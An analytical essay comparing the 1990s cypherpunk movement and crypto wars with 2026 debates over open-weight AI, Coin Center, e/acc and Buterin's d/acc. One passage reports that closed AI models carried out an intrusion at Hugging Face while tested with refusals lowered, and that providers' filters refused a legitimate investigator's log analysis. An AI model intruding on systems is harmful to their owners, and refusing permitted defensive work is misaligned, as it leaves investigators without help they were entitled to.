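# The 1990s cypherpunk movement as an analogy for open-weight AI

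## What the cypherpunks believed, built and won

The cypherpunks were programmers and activists who, in the 1990s, wrote and published encryption software so that people could keep their communications private whether or not governments approved. Their name now comes up in disputes about artificial intelligence, especially about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, and a developer who publishes them cannot take them back. Many defenders of publishing weights say the cypherpunks fought the same fight over encryption and won. Whether the comparison helps them depends a good deal on what the cypherpunks argued and why the US government gave way.

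### The list and Hughes's manifesto

In May 1992 Eric Hughes, a programmer, and Tim May, a physicist who had retired from Intel at 34 on his stock options, spent three days discussing how slowly academic cryptography was becoming usable software. Academics had published methods for secret messages, anonymous mail and digital cash, but almost none of these existed as software that a person could run. May (1994) recalled in *The Cyphernomicon*, a book-length set of questions and answers about the group, that even the best-known method was barely available more than fifteen years after its invention. Hughes hosted a gathering that September. A mailing list started almost immediately afterward on a machine belonging to John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems, who also lent his company's offices for monthly meetings. Jude Milhon, a fellow hacker, named the group "cypherpunks", a pun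 on "cipher" and "cyberpunk". By 1994 the group had 500 to 700 members by May's estimate, including many students and programmers, and no charter or leader.

The group's best-known argument is in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (Hughes, 1993). It distinguishes a private matter, which one doesn't want the whole world to know, from a secret, which one doesn't want anybody to know. Privacy is therefore "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". People who buy a magazine with cash keep that power because the clerk learns nothing about them, but they lose it by paying in a way that reveals their name. So Hughes wants systems in which each party to a transaction learns only what the transaction requires. This calls for anonymous payment, encrypted mail, and digital signatures for when people want to identify themselves.

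Hughes rules out laws against passing on what one knows about other people, since he ranks free speech even above privacy. He also thinks it foolish to expect governments or corporations to grant privacy out of kindness, because both gain from talking about us. People must therefore make privacy for themselves, and because nobody gets much of it unless many others use the same privacy systems, somebody has to write the software and give it away. This is the argument behind Hughes's line "Cypherpunks write code." Publication also protects the software, since laws against cryptography stop at a nation's border and no government can shut down a program that thousands of people have already copied.

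Members soon applied the slogan beyond programming. Sandy Sandfort, whom May quotes, took it to mean "unilateral effective action as an individual". Founding an offshore digital bank would count, as would searching a government contractor's rubbish and publishing the contents anonymously. Hughes, however, wrote that privacy extends only as far as others cooperate, and he wanted it to be part of a social contract.

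### May's crypto-anarchy

Beyond privacy, May wanted what he called crypto-anarchy, in which encryption and anonymous digital money would put much communication and trade beyond the reach of states. *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1992), which he drafted in 1988 and read aloud at the founding meeting, predicted that people would make contracts without learning each other's legal names, and that governments would lose much of their ability to tax and regulate. May expected states to object by citing drug dealers, tax evaders and threats to national security, and he wrote that many of these concerns "will be valid". He also expected anonymous markets to make assassination and extortion easier to buy, but he thought none of this would stop crypto-anarchy from spreading. In the *Cyphernomicon* he advises people to announce that they never pay extortionists, accepts that some will die as a result,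 and argues that wars and state-sponsored terrorism kill more.

May also coined a phrase that has outlived the mailing list, the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse": drug dealers, money launderers, terrorists and paedophiles. He charged that officials invoke these figures whenever they want to limit what everyone else can do with computers. The charge is in slight tension with the manifesto, which predicted that criminals would be active users. May accepted that the horsemen were real but denied that their existence justified controls on everybody. He had two independent arguments for this. The first was moral, that writing in cipher is no more a crime than speaking to one's friends in Latvian. The second was a forecast that nothing short of a police state could enforce a ban, and perhaps not even that.

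*Crypto Rebels* (Levy, 1993), the *Wired* cover story that made the group famous, also presented the opposing argument. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, warned that unless police could still intercept messages under a court order, encrypted systems would become sanctuaries for organized crime and terrorists. Levy, who plainly liked the cypherpunks, conceded that she had a point. May told Levy that his own side would lose if Americans voted on the question, but he was untroubled because he expected technology to settle the matter without politics.

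Not every member held all these views, as May himself warned. He wrote that the list included "staid Republicans" as well as radical leftists, and added in a note to another mailing list, in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, that some members mainly wanted to take power away from multinational corporations. Perry Metzger, an anarchist, complained that it was unfair to call the rest anarchists when many were openly hostile to anarchism. *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022), a scholarly survey of the term, concludes that the group fits no single political category. Libertarians were nonetheless the largest and loudest camp, and May thought that the hope of weakening governments really drove the list. The beliefs he attributed to most members were narrower: that the state should not snoop, that people have a basic right to protect their conversations, and that they may have to secure this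 right through technology because the law will not. An appeal to "the cypherpunks" can therefore be an appeal to Hughes's goal of privacy or to May's much more demanding goal of anarchy.

### Public keys, PGP and remailers

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a key, and an eavesdropper who intercepted it could read everything that followed. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford solved this problem in 1975 with public-key encryption. As Levy explains, each user has a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the private key, which the owner keeps secret, can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a message by encrypting it with the private key. If the public key decrypts the message, the holder of the matching private key must have encrypted it.

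Diffie had a political motive as well as a mathematical one. While working on a shared computer at MIT, he noticed that users' privacy depended on the administrators, who would hand over anyone's files rather than go to jail for defying a subpoena. A user who holds the only private key doesn't have to rely on an administrator for privacy.

Three MIT scientists turned the idea into a working algorithm, RSA, in 1977, and a company acquired the patents. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had twice gone to jail over anti-nuclear sit-ins, brought it to ordinary personal computers. He released his program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), in June 1991, after missing five mortgage payments to finish it. He gave it away because he feared that the government would soon outlaw such tools, a fear that Ramiro and de Queiroz trace to a surveillance bill then in draft. A friend posted it on the Internet, and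 it reached other countries the next day. The cypherpunks did not yet exist as a group. They first met in the week PGP's second version came out, and everyone there received a copy.

Anonymous remailers were much more the group's own work. Encryption hides a message's contents but not its sender or recipient. A remailer is a server that removes the sender's address and forwards the message. For better protection, the sender encrypts the message in several layers and routes it through several remailers. Each remailer decrypts one layer, which reveals only the next address, so no single operator knows both the sender and the recipient. The cryptographer David Chaum had published the design in 1981.

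Someone who watches the traffic entering and leaving a remailer can match messages by their size and timing, unless the operator delays them, shuffles them in batches and pads them to equal length. Most operators in 1994 did not do all of this, and May advised people to regard the remailers as prototypes. Cypherpunks still used them, including to send a new version of PGP out of the United States despite the export laws. May was also waiting for digital cash, which did not arrive until Bitcoin.

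### Why the arithmetic favours the defender

The cypherpunks' confidence had a solid basis in arithmetic. An attacker who doesn't have the key or know of a flaw in the cipher has to try keys one after another, and each extra bit of key length doubles the number of possible keys.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group Gilmore had co-founded, built a machine to do this for under $250,000. Its target was DES, the federal encryption standard since 1977, which uses 56-bit keys. Gilmore reported a speed of more than 88 billion keys a second; Rambus' *DES Key Search* gives more than 92 billion when it found the key. The times below are for a complete search at a round 90 billion keys a second.

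| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.3 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

EFF found its key after 56 hours, having tried about a quarter of the possibilities. This was slightly lucky, since an attacker has to try half of them on average. Similar luck would not help against the 128-bit key in the bottom row, because a billion of these machines would still need about 120 billion years to try every possibility. A home computer encrypts about as quickly with a 128-bit key as with a 56-bit key, but the longer key multiplies the attacker's work by nearly 5 × 10^21. PGP's second version already used a cipher with 128-bit keys.

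The calculation covers only attacks that work by trying keys. An attacker may instead steal the key, bug the computer or find a mathematical shortcut, and public-key systems such as RSA need far longer keys, which do slow the user down. But where the calculation applies, a private person can stop a state from reading their encrypted data. The calculation also explains a 1992 compromise between the National Security Agency (NSA) and software companies, which let the companies readily export ciphers with 40-bit keys.

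### The crypto wars

Writers call this period's disputes over civilian encryption the crypto wars. US law put cryptographic tools on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and bombers, so exporting them required a licence. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but Levy pointed out that the export rules weakened domestic encryption too, because companies like Microsoft and Apple saw no profit in making one product for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else.

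In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. It used key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key so that the authorities can decrypt. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy. With every call the chip sent a block of data, which police who had obtained both halves could use to work out the key to that conversation. Key escrow brought back the trusted third party that Diffie had designed public-key encryption to eliminate.

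In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans that May cites, 80 per cent opposed Clipper after the pollsters told them about it, though May added that a question about terrorists and "unbreakable encryption" would probably have produced a different answer. Then in 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T and a participant in the list, found a flaw. The chip verified its block of police data with a checksum of only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values, so a user could keep generating false blocks until one passed, and then use the government's strong cipher without giving the government access. By September of that year, May had noted that the administration had backed off. Few people bought the phones, though officials kept proposing other versions of escrow for the rest of the decade.

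The investigation of Zimmermann began in February 1993, when two customs officials came to ask him how PGP had left the country. He had not sold it or sent it abroad himself. Federal prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ever decided whether posting a program on the Internet amounts to exporting it.

Meanwhile, MIT Press showed how odd the export rules were by printing PGP's source code, the text programmers write and read, as a book in 1995. The controls did not cover books, so anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. Volunteers in Europe did so with a later version in 1997. The State Department had already told another cypherpunk, Phil Karn, that he could export a cryptography textbook but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. EFF published the design of its code-breaking machine on paper for the same reason.

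Two lawsuits directly challenged the export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program as a student at Berkeley and wanted to post it online. According to Judge Betty Fletcher's appeal opinion, *176 F.3d 1132*, a district court held in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment. It then held, the same year, that the export rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996. Bernstein won again under the new rules in 1997, in a ruling that MTSU's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California)* still treats as the leading case.

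In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher found that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion over scientific publication, with too few procedural safeguards. RCFP's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* quotes her as writing that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* explained that the decision voided the rules for all source code, not only Bernstein's, because he had challenged the rules themselves. The decision did not cover compiled software.

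People usually mean this opinion when they say that a court declared code to be speech, but it has no force as precedent. Chief Judge Hug withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999), but the rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the government exempted publicly available source code from licensing, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and in 2003 a judge dismissed Bernstein's challenge to the revised rules.

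Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs for his course, got a ruling that still stands. He lost in the trial court, but in April 2000 the appeals court for his region reversed, holding in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that the government has more room to regulate code than an essay, because code also makes computers do things. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful, since the rules had changed by then. Anyone who wants to extend the argument to model weights has to start from this ruling.

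### Why the controls fell

The January 2000 rules loosened controls on source code and also let companies export ordinary commercial products with keys of any length, usually after a single government review. That breadth suggests that commercial interests, and not only Bernstein's lawsuit, shaped the outcome. Bernstein had asked for the freedom to publish, and a government worried only about losing in court could have exempted published source code and kept its limits on commercial products.

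Software companies had wanted those limits relaxed for years, and by 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had signed on to a bill to do so. Levy's later book *Crypto*, excerpted in Salon (2001), describes how businesses by 2000 saw encryption as the answer to nearly everything, from private corporate networks to online medical records. They even expected it to stop people from copying their music and films, although May had promised that cryptography would cut the barbed wire around intellectual property.

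The activists' share of the credit is harder to measure, and people who were close to the events disagree about it. In *Steven Levy*, an online discussion of the book on The WELL, one reader protested that the book pushed Gilmore and his friends to the edges of a story in which they had done enormous amounts of work. The complaint is partly fair. Blaze's discovery embarrassed Clipper's backers, PGP showed that one man's program could spread around the world in a day, and EFF's machine disproved the official claim that 56-bit keys were enough. But foreign competitors would have made the export rules look futile even without the list's help. By late 1997, according to figures that EFF cites, 281 foreign products already contained DES. Most likely, activists and litigants made the controls hard to defend, and commercial pressure determined how far they were loosened.

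Very few people used the activists' own software. Levy guessed in 1993 that PGP had "probably thousands" of users in the United States, and he noted that it made e-mail more trouble to send. May admitted that persuading others to protect themselves was not among his highest priorities. Levy also saw that encryption would become routine only if the big software companies built it in, so that people used it without having to choose it. That is roughly what happened, first with web browsers and later with messaging apps. Hughes had written that nobody gets privacy unless everybody does. He had also told people not to count on the beneficence of corporations, but corporations were largely responsible for bringing encryption to everybody.

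## The case that open-weight AI is the same fight

*America Should Out-Open China* (Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper 2026), a paper from the Washington cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, describes open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency that anyone can use without permission as "fronts in the same fight". It calls for people to be free to have lawful technology with no chokepoint for the government to use. A chokepoint is an intermediary who can see or stop what everyone else does. Under the Clipper plan, it would have been the agencies that held the keys. In AI, it is the company that runs a closed model on its own servers, which can read each request, refuse it, and cut the customer off. Nobody has that power over a person who has downloaded the weights. The paper refers to "the first Crypto War" but never mentions the cypherpunks.

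The government had used such a chokepoint six weeks earlier. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export two of them to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world. The restriction has since ended. No official could have forced the shutdown of a model already on its users' machines.

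Coin Center also answers the objection that somebody must be accountable for a powerful system. It agrees that accountability should follow power, and concludes that a developer who cannot stop or command users should not be liable for what they do. Insisting on an intermediary anyway would require someone to build that power back into the system.

### The Clipper argument

Criminals and hostile states would never have volunteered to use Clipper, because strong encryption without a back door already existed and was spreading around the world. The back door would therefore have weakened security only for people who accepted the government's product. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues conclude more generally that a defender with a deliberately weakened tool will eventually lose to an attacker with an unweakened one. When AI companies make their models refuse anything that looks like hacking, defenders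 put up with the refusals while attackers find a model that doesn't refuse. Coin Center calls such safety rules "friendly fire".

The argument depends on attackers already having good unrestricted models, which was at least partly true by the summer of 2026. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. But attackers have such models because developers publish them. The Clipper argument is therefore a strong reason not to restrict models that are already public, but a much weaker reason to publish more capable ones. Coin Center would reply that Chinese developers will publish them anyway.

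The paper acknowledges that these technologies "WILL empower criminals as well as dissidents", as May had said of encryption, and proposes punishing bad conduct after the fact. It justifies this approach by arguing that people are fallible, and that concentrated power is therefore more dangerous than a handful of criminal gangs.

They cite a break-in that July at Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for downloading open models. An AI agent had carried out the intrusion and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take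 days. Neither the attacker's data nor the passwords and keys it referred to left the company.

Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own closed models had carried out the intrusion while it was testing their hacking ability with their refusals turned down. This fits Coin Center's account well in one respect, because the defender's tools refused and the attacker's did not. But the attacker's model came from a leading developer that had relaxed its own safeguards for a test, rather than from a criminal's search for an unrestricted model. A rule about publishing weights would not have affected that test.

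Open weights were one of several possible remedies for the refusals. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, concluded that American companies should refuse less. Either change could have dealt with the refusals, but the log would still have left the company and the staff would still have had to ask for access. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but his company's disclosure is more careful than his allies have been, and adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

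The case shows that refusals can obstruct a legitimate investigator at the worst moment, and that a model running on the investigator's own machines can be good enough to take over. It doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show how many attacks the same refusals prevent, because when an attacker gives up there is no incident to disclose.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a dangerous path because nobody can monitor public weights for abuse or revoke access to them. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, replies in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei worries about were never customers. This goes too far, since an attacker may be using a closed model. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought its intruder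 might well be running on a jailbroken closed model, and the provider of such a model could have cut the intruder off.

### Privacy for dissidents

Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, starts from privacy, as Hughes did. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), he imagines a dissident planning the next day's protest with an AI assistant. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, her questions never reach a company. She also doesn't need a credit card from a bank the company trusts, a requirement that Gladstein says shuts out billions of people.

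Diffie wanted public-key encryption so that people wouldn't have to trust an administrator with their secrets. A local model offers a dissident the same protection, although it won't help her if the police seize her laptop.

Gladstein concedes that local AI is "still in the early stages". Anyone can run a small model on a phone, but he says models of that size are too weak for the personal agents activists need, which must carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Hugging Face could investigate its break-in privately because it had the hardware to run a large model. In the comments under its disclosure, one reader asked whether smaller organisations could do the same, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would run GLM 5.2 well enough. A newspaper might manage that, but a dissident with a phone probably can't, so for now she has to choose between privacy and a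 capable assistant. PGP's users didn't face that choice, because their home computers could run ciphers as strong as anyone's.

Still, people with a decent laptop and modest needs do benefit. Gladstein reports that activists he has worked with have used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down, though he does not say how much of this they did with local models.

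### Whether weights are speech

Bernstein and Junger persuaded judges that the First Amendment protects source code, and some defenders of open models want the same protection for weights. The Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the Commerce Department in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models. Critics of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, made a similar argument. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, they reasoned that weights are like code, code is speech, and a law against distributing weights is therefore censorship. The article was written by people who disagreed about the bill but agreed that this argument was weak.

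The objection is that weights do things without expressing ideas. The judges in *Junger* noted that programmers exchange ideas in source code, but another Lawfare article contends that weights are purely instructions for a machine. Nobody learns the developers' ideas by reading the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot.

Advocates can point out that the *Junger* ruling protected source code even though code also makes computers act. Researchers also exchange weights, and they study and alter them to learn how models work. These arguments give a publisher grounds to challenge a restriction in court, but a judge could still uphold it because of what the weights can do.

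A February 2026 ruling makes even that first step harder. New Jersey had made it a crime to give files for 3D-printing guns to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer, and Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote that the case "treads fresh ground" on the protection of computer code. The appeals court accepted that code can be speech. But the company lost because it had not offered enough facts to prove that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is covered by the First Amendment without further proof, and said the courts of appeals were now split on the question.

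Under the February test, a developer would presumably have to explain what its weights express and to whom. This would be much easier to explain for the paper describing the model or the source code used to train it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. Those protections would give publishers some of what Bernstein wanted without a court having to decide whether weights are speech.

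Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on strategy at OpenAI, wants the courts to protect AI and considers the First Amendment questions the most important in AI law. But *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes him urging his allies to get beyond "'code is speech' copium" ("copium" is slang for a comforting delusion).

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos" and founded the company Extropic, set out its theory in 2022 with a co-author known as bayeslord. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts with thermodynamics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and dissipate more energy. They argue that this tendency produces life, and also intelligence, because intelligence helps living things find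 resources. They see capitalism as another form of intelligence, since it moves resources to whatever makes use of them. In their view, regulators cannot steer such a system well because they see only part of it and rely on crude models of the rest.

The *Notes* then borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Verdon and bayeslord infer that a society adapts faster when it permits more variety, and that regulation slows adaptation. They want people to follow "the will of the universe" towards larger and cleverer civilisations, biological or otherwise. A commenter asked whether a doctor should decline to treat a cancer patient on the same grounds. The objection is fair, because even if physics makes an outcome more likely, people still need a reason to want it.

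The *Notes* never mention the cypherpunks. They come closest when they describe competing "network states", communities with different rules, in a world where "code is law", an idea May might have liked. Turing Church's sympathetic *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* traces e/acc's interests to the extropian mailing lists, where futurists discussed biotechnology, mind uploading and space as well as crypto. E/acc's writers seem to appeal to the cypherpunks rarely, if at all. People who build decentralised networks do so more readily. Benet's talk *How to be cypherpunk*, for example, ranges from PGP and the crypto wars to mass surveillance and autonomous robots.

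E/acc shares the cypherpunks' distrust of central control. Verdon and bayeslord warn that a hierarchy fails when corruption reaches the top, and in an interview for Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), Verdon discussed a "Second Amendment for AI", after the American right to bear arms. But their reasons differ from Hughes's. The *Notes* say that even planners with total surveillance, a "CCP-style panopticon", would fail to control society well, while Hughes would have objected even if they succeeded.

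Faster AI development and openness can also conflict. Ball has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", because cheap copies discourage investment in the next frontier model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this claim. Coin Center answers that investors will earn money from hosting, hardware or applications instead, as they did when the internet's protocols were free. If Ball is right, a consistent accelerationist would have to give up open weights, but a cypherpunk who wanted privacy could still support them.

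In March 2026 Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, who wants acceleration with more care about who gains power. The programme notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) describe the e/acc position as "go faster, progress is the only path forward". The two men spent about 18 of the 98 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally. They mainly disagreed about whether anyone can steer acceleration. May had similarly predicted that technology would settle the encryption question whatever voters wanted.

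The podcast belongs to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies and cryptocurrencies. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen is connected to the crypto wars because he also co-founded Netscape, whose browser brought encryption to people who had never heard of PGP. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 is the best-known published work sympathetic to e/acc, and it lists Beff Jezos among its "patron saints". In it, Andreessen argues that technology and free markets will solve most human problems, and his list of enemies includes "trust and safety", the work of policing abuse on online services, according to VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejects Andreessen's claim that he is offering neither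 politics nor utopia.

In the manifesto, Andreessen also wants America and its allies to be militarily strong, and expects technology to make them so. His position is very different from that of Zimmermann, who took part in anti-nuclear sit-ins, and from that of a mailing list whose main opponent was the NSA. Verdon's *Notes* do not discuss armies, so the enthusiasm for military strength belongs more to Andreessen's branch of the movement than to its founding theory. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the critic Molly White regards e/acc as a thin philosophical veneer on the technology industry's usual impulses. That seems too harsh for the *Notes*, which are too strange to be just a sales pitch, but it is reasonable to consider a venture firm's investments when reading its case against regulation.

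### The July letter and Washington

The day after Coin Center published its essay, 25 companies and organisations issued *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open models. The signatories included Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face and Palantir, which sells software to the military. By August about 270 had signed, among them Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

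The signatories cite the open-source programmers of the 1980s but don't mention the cypherpunks or the crypto wars. They even recommend open-source software because the US military depends on it. They argue that open models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They admit that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they answer, much as Coin Center does, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

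Most of the letter's signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and, according to Gladstein, has acquired Hugging Face. Many other signatories build products on models and would rather not rent those models from a competitor. Krikorian, whose employer Mozilla signed, says open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about four per cent of the money, and he calls the gap "the prize". The letter also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which helps companies catch up with the leaders. These commercial interests don't make the arguments wrong, and commercial pressure also did much to loosen the encryption rules. But they do suggest that many signatories might lose interest in open models if closed ones became cheap. OpenAI's signature suggests that a company can endorse the letter without giving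 up closed models.

The restrictions they feared had mostly not arrived by December 2026. In August the White House settled on a system for testing powerful models before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar 2026) reported that the system exempts American open models and asks only the makers of the most capable closed American models to submit them, voluntarily. Two months later the administration had still not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) called it a de facto licensing system whose coverage remained unclear. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) found no general ban on Chinese open models in October, only limits on government purchasing and efforts to prevent distillation.

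This reverses the situation of the 1990s, when the export rules applied to anyone who wanted to put encryption code online. In 2026 the government acted first against closed models, which it could reach through the companies that ran them. Khawam points out that export controls can do little about weights once they are public, though they may still work at other chokepoints. Advocates of open models are therefore mostly trying to keep a freedom they already have. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) singles out lower cost as the benefit.

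## Buterin's d/acc: what it keeps and what it drops

Vitalik Buterin founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers maintain with nobody in charge. His programme, d/acc, aims to speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin keeps the cypherpunks' distrust of central control and fears chokepoints as much as Coin Center does. But he drops May's willingness to release a tool and accept whatever follows, and he has proposed a chokepoint that could shut down most of the world's AI computing.

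### Two essays from 2023

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, November 2023) introduced d/acc in response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done immense good and that delaying it does harm. But he doesn't think the pursuit of profit alone will lead to the right technologies. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to act.

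He also rejects the view that AI is "just another technology" like encryption, guns and the printing press. He grants that people who feared those inventions were wrong on balance, but he sees AI as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours, which makes it more like humans surpassing monkeys than like the telephone. His view therefore conflicts with citing the crypto wars as evidence that fears of AI will also prove exaggerated.

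He appealed to the cypherpunks by name a month later, in *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again* (Buterin, 2023), but that essay is about Ethereum and makes no argument about AI. He complains that transaction fees, which at times passed $100, had driven away everyone except gamblers, and he wants developers to return to older values, including decentralization (an application keeps working even if its developers disappear) and censorship resistance (no central party can interfere with a particular user). A downloaded model meets both standards, which may be why readers often merge the two essays into a single cypherpunk case for open AI, though Buterin didn't make that case in either.

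Even on Ethereum, Buterin is milder than May. He recommends privacy systems that let honest users hide among one another but exclude known criminals. He also thinks PGP largely failed to get everyone to hold cryptographic keys, and that cryptocurrency succeeded with millions of people because it gave them a financial reason to hold one.

Buterin (2025) linked the two essays in *d/acc*, a January 2025 post marking the programme's first year, where he described d/acc as an extension of crypto's underlying values to other areas of technology. By his account, then, d/acc owes something to the cypherpunks, but mostly through cryptocurrency.

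### Why easy defence helps free societies

The theory behind d/acc starts from geography. Buterin observes that mountains protected the Swiss and the anarchist societies of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, while the open Eurasian steppe produced conquerors. Free and decentralized societies can last where defence is easy, because people can stay safe without a powerful ruler. If attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or somebody offers to protect them and then never gives up power.

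Buterin thinks AI could make a despot's rule permanent. Despots used to have limited attention, and their opponents could regroup in distant parts of the country. He fears that a few hundred people, or even a board of five, could control a whole nation by using AI to watch everyone and interpret what it sees.

Buterin's geographical evidence is selective. Afghanistan is famously hard to conquer, and its people are not free. But his argument requires only that freedom is hard to keep when attack is easy, which is much more plausible than the claim that easy defence guarantees freedom.

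He wants to change the landscape by building defences of four kinds:

- **Physical defence** mostly means infrastructure that survives a disaster. Buterin expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts and initial radiation, so he favours tools that let communities manage without distant suppliers.
- **Biological defence** includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that people can make locally from open-source instructions. In the 2025 post he imagines a city in 2042 that stops a pandemic because about 60 per cent of residents follow basic advice from their pocket air testers, with no mandates.
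- **Cyber defence** covers attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is. His examples include phones with a separate secure chip, and browsers that keep a web application away from the user's other files.
- **Information defence** is for cases where people disagree about who is attacking whom. He likes Community Notes, the system on Twitter that shows corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum, and prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

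His cyber defences also include zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove one fact without revealing any others. Someone could use a digital passport to prove that they are a citizen and haven't already voted in a poll, without revealing who they are. Hughes's manifesto called for tools of this kind.

Buterin argues that good defences also weaken the case for controlling people. If computers are secure, the police have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, officials have less reason to restrict people who might spread disease. May answered the Four Horsemen argument by denying that such criminals justified controls, whereas Buterin wants to make them less dangerous so that fewer voters demand controls.

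The cypherpunks had little need for such a theory, because encryption already favoured the defender overwhelmingly. Buterin has in effect turned that property into a test for other technologies. He admits that the test gives unclear results in borderline cases. AI is especially hard to classify, since a model that finds flaws in software can help whoever runs the model, attacker or defender, and he doesn't classify AI as a whole as defensive.

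### Open AI without defence

Some people call themselves d/acc and describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Buterin regards this as e/acc with decentralization added, and he rejects it. Spreading a powerful technology widely may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group you fear most, but it doesn't address the danger that attack will be easy, which leads back to catastrophe or to the permanent protector. It also offers no good answer to the possibility that humans as a whole lose power to AIs. The criticism applies to May too, though Buterin doesn't mention him here. May expected anonymous markets to make assassination easy to buy. If they did, frightened people would probably want a stronger state.

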